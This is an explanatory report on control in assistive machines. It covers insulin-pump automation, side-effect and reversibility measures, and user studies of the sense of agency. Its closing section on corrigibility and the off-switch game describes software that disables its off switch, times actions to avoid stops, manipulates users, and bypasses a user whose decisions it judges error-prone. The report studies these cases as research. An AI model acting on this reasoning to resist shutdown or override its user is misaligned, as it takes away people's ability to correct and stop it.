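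Another system, the Omnipod 5, can reduce automation without ending it, using a limited automatic mode for periods when sensor readings are missing. *Impact of Omnipod 5 automated insulin delivery on continuous glucose monitoring metrics* reports a median of 99% of the time in automatic mode, with about 2% of that, a little over three hours a week, in the limited mode.

Users have sometimes responded to handovers and other demands by giving up the automation. In *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, 71 children started with a hybrid system and used its automatic mode 78% of the time at four weeks but only 63% at six months. Ten eventually stopped using it. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes*, a review, reports that up to a third of users of a first-generation system abandoned the algorithm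 within three to six months. The reasons included frustration with the technology, more work than they had expected, and problems with cost and supply. The review suggests that newer systems may do better, and the 780G and Omnipod figures are consistent with that. However, people who abandon a system may drop out of its usage data, which would inflate those figures.

Alarms add to the burden on users. *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts*, a 2026 survey, found that 49% of 515 people with automated delivery had alarms several times a day, compared with 32% of 244 people who used only a glucose sensor. About 40% of the automated group found alarms often or always annoying, compared with 29% of the sensor-only group, yet 60% of the automated group rated them often or always effective. The survey covered all alarms, not just handovers, and the groups may have differed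 in other ways. Even so, a designer who adds an alarm to every reversion should expect some users to switch the machine off.

Returning to manual mode doesn't remove insulin already in the body. Depending on their settings, the pumps count a dose as active for about two hours to more than four hours. Someone who has had too much insulin can eat sugar, which counteracts the insulin but doesn't remove it, and too much sugar raises her glucose again.

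### Relative reachability

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error to collect a reward, have tried to measure how much an action closes off. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted an agent that avoids unnecessary damage without a list of everything it mustn't break. Their measure starts with R(x; y), the reachability of state y from state x. This is 1 if the agent is already in y, shrinks with every step needed to get there, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. The penalty for being in state s when the baseline state is b is

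d(s; b) = (1/N) × the sum over all states y of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where N is the number of states. In words, it is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. States that have become easier to reach count as zero.

Suppose a household robot can leave a mug on the table, on the shelf or broken. Moving the mug between the table and the shelf takes one step, as does breaking it, and each step multiplies reachability by 0.9. In the baseline, the mug is on the table.

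| State to reach | From the table (baseline) | From the shelf | From broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the table | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| On the shelf | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Broken | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.1 / 3 ≈ 0.03 | (1 + 0.9) / 3 ≈ 0.63 |

The penalty for breaking the mug is 19 times the penalty for putting it on the shelf. The agent multiplies the penalty by a weight β and subtracts the result from its reward for the task. With β = 10, breaking the mug takes 6.3 points off the reward, so the agent would walk round the mug unless the shortcut added more than 6.3 points.

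A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking a hundred more. Relative reachability does penalize further damage, but the added penalty can be smaller. Two mugs, for example, have nine combined states. If we ignore the discount for steps, breaking one mug puts six of the nine out of reach, a penalty of 0.67. Breaking the other removes only two more, which adds 0.22. The robot therefore has a third as much reason to protect the second mug, although the owner may like them equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, which might correct this.

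The exact calculation is also infeasible in a real home, because thirty objects that can each be in ten places have 10^30 possible arrangements. Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure only in small grid worlds and say that anything more complex would need an approximation.

### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can reverse the answer. Krakovna and colleagues tested three.

Using the agent's starting state as the baseline, the obvious choice, gives the agent a reason to stop other people from changing the world. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. An agent that used this baseline with relative reachability took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it. A household robot with the same penalty might move a woman's lunch out of her reach.

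Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so a rescued vase counted as a deviation from this baseline. In several versions, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. A robot asked to take a burning pan off the stove could have a similar reason to put it back.

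The third baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at its latest step only. The calculation also projects the futures with and without that step's action, to catch later effects. With this baseline, relative reachability led to the desired behaviour in all three main tests. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate a remaining flaw with a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driver does nothing. Spilling coffee in the car does no damage compared with a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for it.

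An exoskeleton in mid-stride has this problem because doing nothing means a fall, and almost any clumsy movement seems harmless compared with a fall. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say one is hard to define for every task. Designers of assistive machines may have an easier job, because they already need an approved exit for each phase of the movement and can use it as the baseline. If that exit is "finish the step and stand", a stumble counts as damage.

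The penalty also doesn't guarantee that a stop button keeps working. In another test with the do-nothing baseline, versions that penalised only lost options let the agent disable its own off switch. Penalising any change in options prevented this, but it can discourage changes that people want.

### Learning what can be undone

A robot could instead learn from experience which actions it can take back. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) define an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability of returning to the state before it that any later behaviour could achieve. That is hard to calculate, so they use the order of events as a clue. For example, a robot that has watched a kitchen for a month will have seen eggs break but never become whole again, while it will have seen cupboard doors both open and close.

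Grinsztajn and colleagues' method takes two observations from the same stretch of experience, shuffles them, and trains a neural network to predict which came first. If the network can't predict the order, the score is about 0.5 and the change is probably reversible. They prove that, for a given way of behaving, the true chance of returning is at most twice the score, so a score of 0.03 means a chance of 6% or less. One version of their agent is penalized for hard-to-reverse changes. Another rejects any action whose score is too low and draws new ones until one passes.

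The order of events is an imperfect clue to whether an action can be undone. If a user always has her tea before her pudding, the network may wrongly predict that she cannot have tea after pudding. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this problem by having the agent vary its behaviour, which is sensible in a simulation but less so when the agent is helping someone at a meal.

In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), an agent uses a reversibility classifier to decide when it needs a person to step in. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, object that the 2021 method never undoes a bad step. Their agent records how often it gets back to each state within a set number of steps, and it cancels a move that turns out much worse than expected. In a toy world with a cliff, this reduced the number of falls by more than 99.8%. But it cancels a move by putting the simulated agent back where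 it was before, and a physical robot can't undo effects such as spilled soup that way.

The most informative test so far is *REVERSAL-BENCH*, by two researchers at Apple (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026). They built simulated tasks in which they could make mistakes gradually harder to recover from. They could also save the simulation at any point and search for a way back, which let them reliably label each state as recoverable or not. They found a basic flaw in judging by order. An object that has fallen out of reach and stopped moving looks the same from one moment to the next, so the classifier can't tell it from an object resting safely on the table.

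Shaik and Venkataraman then trained a safety filter to predict whether the agent could still recover, and to take over if the prediction was too low. In a navigation task with a small trap, the filter reduced the share of runs that ended in the trap from 63% to zero. It helped much less with a robot arm pushing a cube near the edge of a table. At one difficult setting, the filter's predictions scored 0.976 out of 1, yet the cube was lost in 95% of runs with or without the filter. Even a filter with perfect knowledge did no better, because the arm couldn't reach round the sliding cube to block it. They conclude that in such cases the filter is useful mainly as an alarm that calls a person.

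In one test, the vision-language model Qwen2-VL judged from camera images whether a state was recoverable. Its direct answers scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal features scored above 0.95, but such classifiers didn't carry over to very different tasks. Qwen2-VL dates from 2024 and newer models may do better, but until someone shows that they do, a robot shouldn't rely on asking a model whether it can undo an action.

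All these measures depend on who undoes the effect. An arm bolted to a table can't reach a phone dropped on the floor, but a caregiver in the room can pick it up in seconds. If the user is a woman who is alone and can't bend down, she may be unable to call anyone until evening.

### Help that nobody can undo

Much useful help is irreversible. Nobody can take back a swallowed mouthful, a pill or a haircut, and a robot that avoided all irreversible actions couldn't feed anyone. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point with an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. They let a large enough reward outweigh the penalty for irreversible effects. Somebody still has to choose the penalty's weight, β, and the penalty alone doesn't distinguish a pill the user wanted from one she didn't.

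Undoing an action can also do harm. If a robot has given someone drain cleaner by mistake, making her vomit would burn her throat a second time. In milder cases, undoing takes effort. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that plays a person whose household robot has moved something unasked. In one case, the robot has put a laptop on the sofa, and the person plans to take it to the desk later. Under the instructions, moving the laptop back first would be wasteful. A designer therefore can't assume that people approve of whatever they leave in place. A user who can't lift a laptop may have to ask the same robot to fix its mistake.

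A natural reply is that confirmation should grow stricter as reversibility falls. The robot would open the curtains without asking, but ask before pouring away the milk. This is a good starting point, but reversibility is only part of what matters. A confirmation is worth its cost roughly when

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, q is the chance that the user would catch the error when asked, L is the loss that remains after any repair, and c is the cost of asking.

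Suppose asking takes five seconds and, for now, that the user would catch every error. If the robot brings the wrong book 2% of the time and swapping it takes a minute, the expected loss is 1.2 seconds, which is less than the time spent asking, so the robot shouldn't ask. A wrong spoonful is irreversible, but if it happens 1% of the time and is about as bad as wasting a minute, the expected loss is only 0.6 seconds. A wrong pill is no more irreversible, but if it could put her in hospital for a week, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of that gives an expected loss of ten minutes. Strict confirmation therefore makes sense for the pill, but requiring it for every spoonful would ruin the meal.

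Asking her to confirm the pill adds almost nothing if two white tablets look alike, because q is then close to zero. Scanning the pharmacist's label before the arm picks up the packet would protect her better. The best time for any check is the last moment when the mistake is still easy to correct, which for a pill is before it reaches her lips.

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. A woman having an asthma attack shouldn't have to approve a dose from her inhaler twice just because it can't be undone.

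## What user studies show about control, effort and the sense of agency

Users who have a trigger, limits, an override and a safe way to stop an assistive machine may still feel that the machine is in charge. They may also find the controls more trouble than they are worth. User studies examine how much control people feel they have over the machine and how much work they will do to keep that control.

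### Measuring the feeling of control

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people about it. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had people rate four statements about a robot arm, including that it moved "as if it was obeying my will". In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked six questions about control, intention, predictability, free will, decision making and responsibility.

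People give these ratings after the event, and things other than control can affect them. For example, a user may give herself more credit when the arm succeeds. Some participants in the study by Yang and colleagues said that deciding to buy a robot would add to their sense of agency because it would make them responsible for what the robot did, although owning a robot doesn't help a user stop it.

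The other common method uses an effect called intentional binding. People tend to estimate a shorter delay between an action and its result when they caused the result themselves. Suppose a tone sounds 250 milliseconds after a button is pressed. If a participant estimates the delay at 180 milliseconds when she pressed the button and 240 when a machine pushed her finger onto it, the measure is the difference of 60 milliseconds. She doesn't have to think about control, so she is less likely to give the answer she thinks the researchers want. Collier and colleagues distinguish the feeling of agency, which this method is meant to capture, from the judgement of agency that people express in ratings.

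Measuring binding requires one clear action and one clear result, so it doesn't suit a spoon that moves for ten seconds under a joystick, where there is no single delay to estimate. Yang and colleagues also cite recent research that casts doubt on whether implicit measures like this one predict anything that matters to users. Neither method tests whether the person could have prevented the movement.

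### Two early studies with disabled users

Researchers still cite a small Florida study as a warning against assuming that disabled people want more automation. In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (2012), Kim, Knudsen and colleagues trained ten people with spinal cord injuries to use a robot arm in three weekly sessions of one to two hours. They randomly assigned each person to manual or automatic mode. In manual mode, users commanded every movement and rotation of the gripper. In automatic mode, they clicked on an object in a camera image and the arm fetched it.

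An earlier paper on the same study, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues (2010), reports the satisfaction scores. Users rated the arm's effect on their competence, adaptability and self-esteem from −3 to +3. The manual group averaged 2.19 and the automatic group 2.00, although automatic mode took much less effort.

That gap is too small to show that people prefer manual control, especially as the automatic group scored higher on self-esteem. Each participant used only one mode, so none could compare the two. The more reliable finding is that a large reduction in effort did not visibly increase satisfaction. The manual group also improved with practice, and by the end both groups took about the same time per task.

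In the automatic group, people who needed more clicks tended to be less satisfied (a correlation of −0.90). The link was weak in the manual group (−0.30). Kim and colleagues infer that users tolerate their own poor performance better than the machine's. This is plausible, but each correlation is based on fewer than ten people.

Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, tested a feeding robot with ten people with mobility impairments, aged 28 to 57. The robot did all the moving in every condition. With low autonomy, the user chose how the fork picked up a piece of fruit, when it approached, and the angle at which it reached the user's mouth. With partial autonomy, the robot made one of these three decisions. Users showed no clear preference for partial autonomy over low autonomy. Eight more people judged the same modes from videos. They seemed to lean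 towards the least autonomy when they expected frequent errors, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Later papers sometimes overstate this result. Collier and colleagues write that participants tended to prefer the modes that took more effort and left them more control, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported no preference. That is still surprising if one expects people always to welcome having decisions made for them.

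People's preferences also depended on the social setting. They preferred to speak to the robot when they ate alone, but rated a web interface more highly at a shared meal, where a spoken command starting with "Alexa" would interrupt the conversation.

### When the machine takes more of the steering

Collier and colleagues studied the sense of agency directly by having 24 people steer a robot arm towards a small can with a joystick. The software blended each push with a straight line to the can, contributing 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the direction. Participants didn't know which percentage was in use.

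All four agency ratings fell as the machine's share of control rose. Most of the change came in the middle of the range, while neighbouring shares near either end felt much alike. Agency ratings tended to be higher in trials where the arm took a longer, less efficient path (correlation 0.52). Collier and colleagues call this a potential trade-off between agency and efficiency, though in some trials with a high machine share, the arm took a nearly ideal path and people still rated their agency above neutral.

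Users could stop the arm equally well in all of these conditions. The software influenced only the arm's direction and the joystick set its speed, so the arm stood still when the user let go, even when the software controlled 100% of the steering. Ratings therefore fell because people could steer less.

Collier and colleagues also propose a measure that software could calculate during use, the angle between the movement the user commands and the movement the arm makes. If the user pushes left at full speed and the software steers forward at the same speed, the angle is about 18 degrees at a 25% machine share, 45 degrees at 50% and 72 degrees at 75%. Larger angles went with lower ratings, which fits the comparator model from psychology. In this model, people compare what they expected from an action with what happened, and a noticeable mismatch weakens their sense of agency.

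The angle measures agreement, so it could help detect frustration, but it doesn't measure how much control she has. If the software does all the steering and she happens to push straight towards the can, the angle is zero even though she has no influence on the direction. A system could adjust itself to keep the angle small either by giving her more control or by guessing better, and the angle wouldn't show which it had done.

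In the second part of the study, participants used a dial to set the machine's share of the steering while fetching a water bottle or a golf ball balanced on a tee. That share averaged close to 50% in 54% of the 192 trials, about 100% in 20%, and zero in 5%. The dial started at 50%, so many of the middle values may come from people who left it alone. But people gave the machine all the steering about four times as often as they kept it all, even though the researchers had told them that speed didn't matter. This is hard to explain if they mainly wanted to feel in control.

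Full assistance was unusually safe to choose in this study because the software always had the correct goal. Participants also left the dial untouched in two-thirds of the trials, and Collier and colleagues suspect that using it in the middle of a task was too demanding.

An earlier study, *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), let users adjust their assistance more gradually. All 17 participants, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, managed to settle on a form of assistance. According to Collier and colleagues, people chose settings that didn't perform best, even after trying the one that did. A designer who tunes an arm for speed alone may therefore end up with settings its user would change.

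### Who programmed the robot, and who operates it

Steering is only one way to influence a machine. Yang and colleagues asked 21 people, aged 18 to 34 and recruited at an American university, to imagine having a household robot at home. They described four versions of the same robot:

- a fully autonomous one that takes commands but can also start chores by itself;
- one that learns chores from the user's demonstrations and then does them by itself;
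- one that a professional operates remotely;
- one that the user operates remotely.

The researchers used the ratings to build a statistical model that predicts the sense of agency for each robot on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | The user programs or operates it | Someone else programs or operates it |
|---|---|---|
| It acts by itself | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| A person operates it | 3.4 | 1.4 |

Involving another person lowered users' ratings of their sense of agency more than letting the robot act by itself did. It made almost no difference whether that person had programmed the robot in advance or was steering it live. Trust raised the ratings substantially, by about 1.25 points. The model predicts that a user will feel roughly as much agency with a remote operator she trusts as with a robot she has taught herself.

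Yang and colleagues conclude that programming a robot oneself can preserve the sense of agency even when the robot acts alone. But "preserve" is too strong for a predicted score of 2.5, which is below the middle of the scale and almost a point below the score for direct control.

The descriptions differed in more than who programmed the robot. People read that they could use a controller to take over the robot they had taught if they didn't like what it was doing. The description of the autonomous robot mentioned no such override, and that robot could start on its own, while the taught one waited to be asked. Either difference could explain some of the taught robot's one-point advantage. A fairer comparison would give both robots the same controller and the same rule about starting.

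Participants then ranked the robots for eight tasks, but the researchers excluded two tasks from the analysis because participants found them confusing. For watering plants and fetching the mail, participants mostly preferred the two robots that act by themselves. For feeding a dog or playing a board game with an ill mother, they most often ranked the robot they would operate themselves first, but disagreed about which should come second. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly chose to operate the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last.

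Nobody in this study had to steer the robot. It is reasonable to want more control when a mistake could cause serious harm, but a person recovering from surgery might change her mind after a few minutes of guiding a robot to the medicine cabinet and back. Some participants gave a lower rating to the robot they would operate themselves because they doubted they could do it well. Direct control also doesn't guarantee safety, since a tired user can pick up the wrong packet too.

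### Meals outside the laboratory

A person who depends on a caregiver at every meal may see control differently from a student using a joystick. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues developed a feeding robot with two men who had quadriplegia, both co-authors of the paper *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025). One of them used to let only his mother feed him, and he hoped that with a robot "it would be me feeding me, and that would be huge". He died before the team could test the system in his home, and a friend of his continued the work.

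The two sides began by listing what can go wrong at a meal. The user may start coughing, get drawn into a conversation, change her mind about a bite or press the wrong button. The robot may fail to pick up the food or stop too far from her face. The plate may shift, the network may fail, or background noise may stop voice control from working. Programming a good response to every problem would be very difficult. The co-author who helped write the list observed that users could resolve many of these problems themselves if they could retry a movement, steer the arm or adapt the robot to their surroundings.

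The team therefore let the user control the sequence through a web app, which she opens on her own device using her usual controls. She chooses a bite by selecting a point on a live picture of the plate. The software then shows three outlines of the food, each with a dot marking roughly where the fork will go in, and she picks one or tries another point. She can pause the robot, go back a step or send it elsewhere at any time, so she can stop the fork's approach if she starts coughing or no longer wants the bite. According to the team's comparison of feeding robots, earlier wheelchair-mounted research systems let the user stop a movement but not restart it.

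She also has a separate emergency stop button within reach, so she can still stop the fork if the app fails or the tablet's battery runs out. A safety program checks the system 60 times a second, and the arm stops if half a second passes without an all-clear.

Five people with motor impairments and one of the community researchers each used the robot to eat a meal of their choice in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. One community researcher then used it at home for five days and ate ten meals, including a snack while he worked, dinner with a caregiver and dinner during a film. Most users rated its usability as at least average, and rated it better than caregivers for independence and control.

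The arm did nearly all the physical work in these meals, though someone else had to set up the robot and cut the food into bites. The users chose the food, decided when to go on and dealt with exceptions, and most felt that this gave them more control than a human helper did. The group was small and included a co-author who had spent years on the system and so was not a neutral judge. But unlike most participants in the joystick studies, these users knew from experience what it was like to be fed by a person.

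### When the machine moves the user first

A user can see which movements a robot arm makes, but electrical muscle stimulation moves her own finger. The current can arrive so close in time to her own effort that she can't tell which of the two moved it.

Engineers use electrical muscle stimulation to speed up reactions. If the stimulation comes well before the person has decided to move, the finger moves quickly but the movement feels imposed. Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019), in *Preemptive Action*, looked for a timing that speeds up the movement without completely losing the sense of agency. Suppose a woman normally presses a button 250 milliseconds after a light comes on. If stimulation makes her press at 120 milliseconds, the press will probably feel like someone else's doing, but at 220 it may feel like her own good reaction. *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional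 binding* also reports a timing at which stimulation sped up a pushing movement while people kept their sense of agency.

Fixed timing suits the user only if she was going to press. Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Myo Action*, built a device that uses electrodes to detect when she is about to, from the electrical activity that appears in a muscle shortly before it moves. Within about 0.3 milliseconds of detecting this activity, the device stimulates the same muscle for 40 milliseconds. This can speed up a movement that has already begun, because a voluntary contraction recruits small, slow muscle fibres first, whereas stimulation also activates the large, fast ones immediately.

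Twelve people, with an average age of 24, tried the device. When they had to press as soon as a light came on, it cut their average reaction time from 199 to 175 milliseconds. In a second task, they had to press when the light was green and hold still when it was red. The researchers compared the device with fixed-time stimulation, which came in every trial regardless of the colour.

| | Triggered by the user's muscle | Fixed time |
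|---|---|---|
| Feeling of control, green light (out of 7) | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Feeling of control, red light (out of 7) | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Correct responses, both colours | 89.2% | 50.4% |
| Average reaction time, green light | 242 ms | 232 ms |

With the fixed timing, people pressed the button on nearly every red light, because they could rarely resist the current. On a green light, the current would also have pressed the button whatever they decided, yet they rated their control two points higher than on a red light, because they wanted the movement. Six of the twelve said they were sometimes confused about whether they or the machine had moved the finger.

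This case suggests that feeling in control doesn't prove that one is in control. A woman decides to press a button, the current moves her finger a moment before her own effort would have, and she says that she did it. She is partly right, since she wanted to press and the press happened, but if the button would have gone down anyway, her decision made no difference. With the muscle-triggered device, she could have the same feeling on a green light and be right, because that device normally does nothing unless she starts to move. Distinguishing the two cases requires checking what happens when she decides not to move.

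The red light is therefore a better test of control than the questionnaire. Researchers could adapt it to an assistive arm by occasionally asking the user to refuse the drink after the arm has started. They would record whether the refusal works and how much control she says she had. If users still report high control when refusals fail, the designers should give more weight to the failures than to the reports.

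Tanaka and colleagues say that their device preserves agency, and it clearly preserves it much better than the fixed timing does. How it compares with unaided movement is unknown, because participants didn't rate their control in the trials without stimulation. The 6.1 rating for red lights also comes mostly from trials in which the device correctly did nothing. The device sometimes fired by mistake, and Tanaka and colleagues attribute the wrong responses to these false activations, which would mean they occurred at no more than about one red light in five.

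The researchers counted false activations by asking participants whether they had felt stimulation when they didn't intend to move. This relies on participants' memory of what they intended, and the experiment was about how hard that can be to judge. If someone began to press when the light was red but would have stopped in time, the stimulation might have completed the press.

Users may also stop trying when their decisions have no effect. One participant described letting their hand go loose because the fixed-time stimulation would trigger anyway, and another stopped paying attention. In the study by Ho and colleagues, people usually recovered from wrong stimulation, but they had time to notice it. When the current lasts only 40 milliseconds, users can't object until after the button has gone down.

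Rehabilitation devices already use a similar trigger, stimulating a patient's muscle only when the muscle's own signal passes a threshold. This could suit someone whose effort is weak but still produces a readable signal. It can't help a person whose muscle gives no signal, and a spasm might set it off.

### Where the results agree and clash

When software takes over steering that people could do themselves, they tend to feel less in control. Collier and colleagues found this with a robot arm, and the prosthetic-hand study found a similar pattern. The findings vary much more on what people want. Users of the prosthetic hand gave manual mode the fewest votes, and participants with a dial rarely turned the assistance off. Feeling in control seems to be one of the things people value, and they will trade it for less effort when errors do little harm.

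Users may not always have to give up control to perform better. In the *Point and Go* experiment, Wang and colleagues changed only how the joystick's directions corresponded to the gripper's movements. People finished their tasks faster than with standard mode switching and gave higher ratings for control, precision and preference. The software made no decisions, so the gains in speed and sense of agency came from better manual control. Some of the apparent conflict between performance and control may come from comparing automation with a clumsy joystick.

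The feeding studies seem to contradict the joystick studies. People who ate with a robot that responded to chewing and talking felt about as much in control as those who signalled for each bite, and most of the users who ate outside the laboratory rated the robot above caregivers for control. One explanation is that people care about what they eat and when, but few care about steering the fork, so a robot can do all the steering without taking away the decisions that matter to them. The two groups also start with different amounts of control. A student who shares a joystick with a robot gives up some control, whereas a person whose caregiver rushes her may gain some from a robot that waits for her.

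How far any of this applies to daily life depends on who took part and for how long.

| Study | Participants | Experience with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 10 with spinal cord injuries | Three weekly sessions |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | 10 with mobility impairments, plus 8 online | Laboratory trials, or videos |
| Collier and colleagues | 24, no disabled participants reported | Laboratory trials |
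| Yang and colleagues | 21, no disabled participants reported | A video and descriptions |
| Nanavati and colleagues | 6 with motor impairments | One meal; for one person, five days at home |
| Tanaka and colleagues | 12, no disabled participants reported | Laboratory trials |

The lack of disabled participants limits how far the findings apply. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) compared 8 people with spinal cord injuries and 12 without as they operated a robot arm. The groups differed in how they used the controls, how the robot performed and how difficult they found the tasks. Collier and colleagues say their findings can't be applied directly to disabled users, who may experience agency differently.

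Short sessions could bias the results in either direction. A one-hour study may undervalue manual control because beginners find it slow, and the group in Florida caught up with the automatic arm only after three weeks. It may also overvalue manual control, because an hour of steering is much less tiring than steering at every meal for a year, which would make people more willing to hand over the work. Novelty adds to the problem, because users may lose their fascination with a prosthetic hand that moves by itself after it has dropped many cups, or they may learn exactly when to trust it.

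## What alignment theory says about a machine that defers to its user

Most assistive machines stop because an engineer built them to, and their software cannot consider how stopping would affect its task. Software that plans ahead can take the stop button into account. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, study whether such software would interfere with the button. They mostly consider systems far more capable than a feeding arm, but their reasoning applies to any machine that chooses actions by their predicted results.

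### How a goal can turn a stop into an obstacle

Suppose a robot arm's software scores a point for every drink it delivers, and picks the movement it predicts will score the most. The user stops one delivery in ten, so a delivery is worth 0.9 points on average. If she stops only one in fifty while watching television, a delivery then is worth 0.98, and the software will wait until she is watching television. A stopped arm delivers nothing, so the scoring favours anything that makes a stop less likely, even though nobody programmed the software to evade her or gave it a fear of being switched off.

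Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite incentives like this one. They set at least four conditions:

- it tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- it doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them;
- it tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports that they have broken;
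- it preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

A physical switch that cuts power to the motors meets only part of the first condition, because it stops the machine but doesn't help anyone change its goals. Ordinary monitoring, like that in the feeding robot by Nanavati and colleagues, can meet much of the condition on broken safety measures. Preserving the ability to shut down is harder, since a switch controls only what it is wired to. If the arm has signaled a kitchen robot to heat soup, cutting the arm's power doesn't turn off the stove.

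No switch can prevent the software from manipulating its user. Even if the switch works every time she presses it, the software could describe a plan so vaguely that she approves it, or start moving when the switch has slipped out of her reach. Soares and colleagues therefore think it unwise to build a system that has reason to resist its creators and merely lacks the means. They also say that simple machines are easy to switch off, and that the problem arises only when a system can consider options such as disabling the button or talking people out of pressing it. Few assistive devices are close to having that ability.

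The definition also names the programmers as the people who may correct the system, and an assistive arm's programmers work for the manufacturer. An arm could therefore satisfy this part of the definition by accepting every remote update that makes it faster, while ignoring a user who keeps asking it to slow down. A definition for assistive machines would have to include the user's corrections, especially the command to stop.

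### Why rewarding a machine for stopping is difficult

The software could be rewarded for obeying a stop, but the reward would have to be exactly right. Suppose a finished meal is worth 10 points. If an obeyed stop is worth 2, the software scores higher by preventing stops. If it is worth 15, the software scores higher by provoking them, perhaps by bumping the spoon against the user's lips until she presses the button. Only a reward of 10 removes both incentives, and the right value changes as the meal goes better or worse than expected.

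Soares and colleagues prove a general version of this and then examine a method called utility indifference, which continually adjusts the reward so that the software's expected reward is the same whether or not anyone presses the button. This removes the simple incentives to prevent or provoke a stop, but the method has other flaws. For example, an agent that writes software for heavy machinery would not give up even a little reward to make that machinery obey the button too.

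The other flaw is that the method can give an agent a reason to press its own stop button. Suppose an agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so an unpressed button would be worth 10. The method gives a pressed button the same value, which raises the expected score to 10, so the agent builds the device.

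Even with a perfect reward, someone would have to define shutting down, which Soares and colleagues consider a separate hard problem. They ask whether a system constructing a building should halt its machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or stay active for days to take the building down. Designers of assistive machines already face a smaller version of this question when a machine has a fork in someone's mouth or an exoskeleton is in mid-stride, so they may know more about it than the theorists do.

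### The off-switch game

Instead of rewarding the machine for stopping, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give it a reason to want the user's decision. Their model has four premises:

- the robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human by her own standards;
- it is uncertain what that is;
- she can tell, at least roughly, whether a proposed action is good for her, and decides accordingly;
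- her decision is the only further information the robot can get.

The robot moves first. It can act without asking the user, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the user either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose an arm is about to bring a drink. The software puts the probability that the drink is good for the user at 0.8, which would be worth +10 to her. With probability 0.2 it would make her ill, which would be worth −20. The three options then have these expected values:

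- acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- switching off: 0
- deferring to a user who always judges rightly: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring to the user is best because she blocks the robot's bad actions and allows the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational user than by acting without asking or switching itself off, and that it does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The result depends on the user's decision carrying information about whether the action is good. If she pressed the off switch at random, deferring would never beat the better of the other two options.

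### What happens when the user makes mistakes

Now suppose the user errs with probability p, whichever kind of drink it is. She allows a good drink with probability 1 − p and a bad one with probability p, so deferring yields

0.8 × 10 × (1 − p) + 0.2 × (−20) × p = 8 − 12p

Deferring to the user beats acting at once, which yields 4, only if the probability p that she errs is below one third. If she errs half the time, deferring yields 2, and a machine that maximises her expected benefit will bypass her.

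As the machine becomes more certain, it takes fewer errors to remove its reason to defer.

| Probability that the drink is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a user who never errs | Deferring is better while errors stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | no error rate is low enough |

As an assistive arm learns its user's habits over the years, it becomes more certain of what she wants, and the lower rows of this table begin to apply. Once it is 99% sure, the calculation favours acting without her even if she makes only one error in forty decisions.

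The machine has a reason to bypass her only if she sometimes stops a good drink. If she wrongly stops a good drink with probability f and misses a bad one with probability m, deferring yields 8 − 8f − 4m in the original example. Without false stops, this never falls below 4, the value of acting without her, even if she misses every bad drink.

For people with an unreliable signal, the rule that is usually safest also gives the software the most reason to act without them. Under that rule, the arm moves only after they approve, so a missed signal does no harm. But each missed approval counts as a false stop. If the software is 99% sure of the drink and the detector misses 5% of her approvals, deferring yields about 9.4 and acting 9.7.

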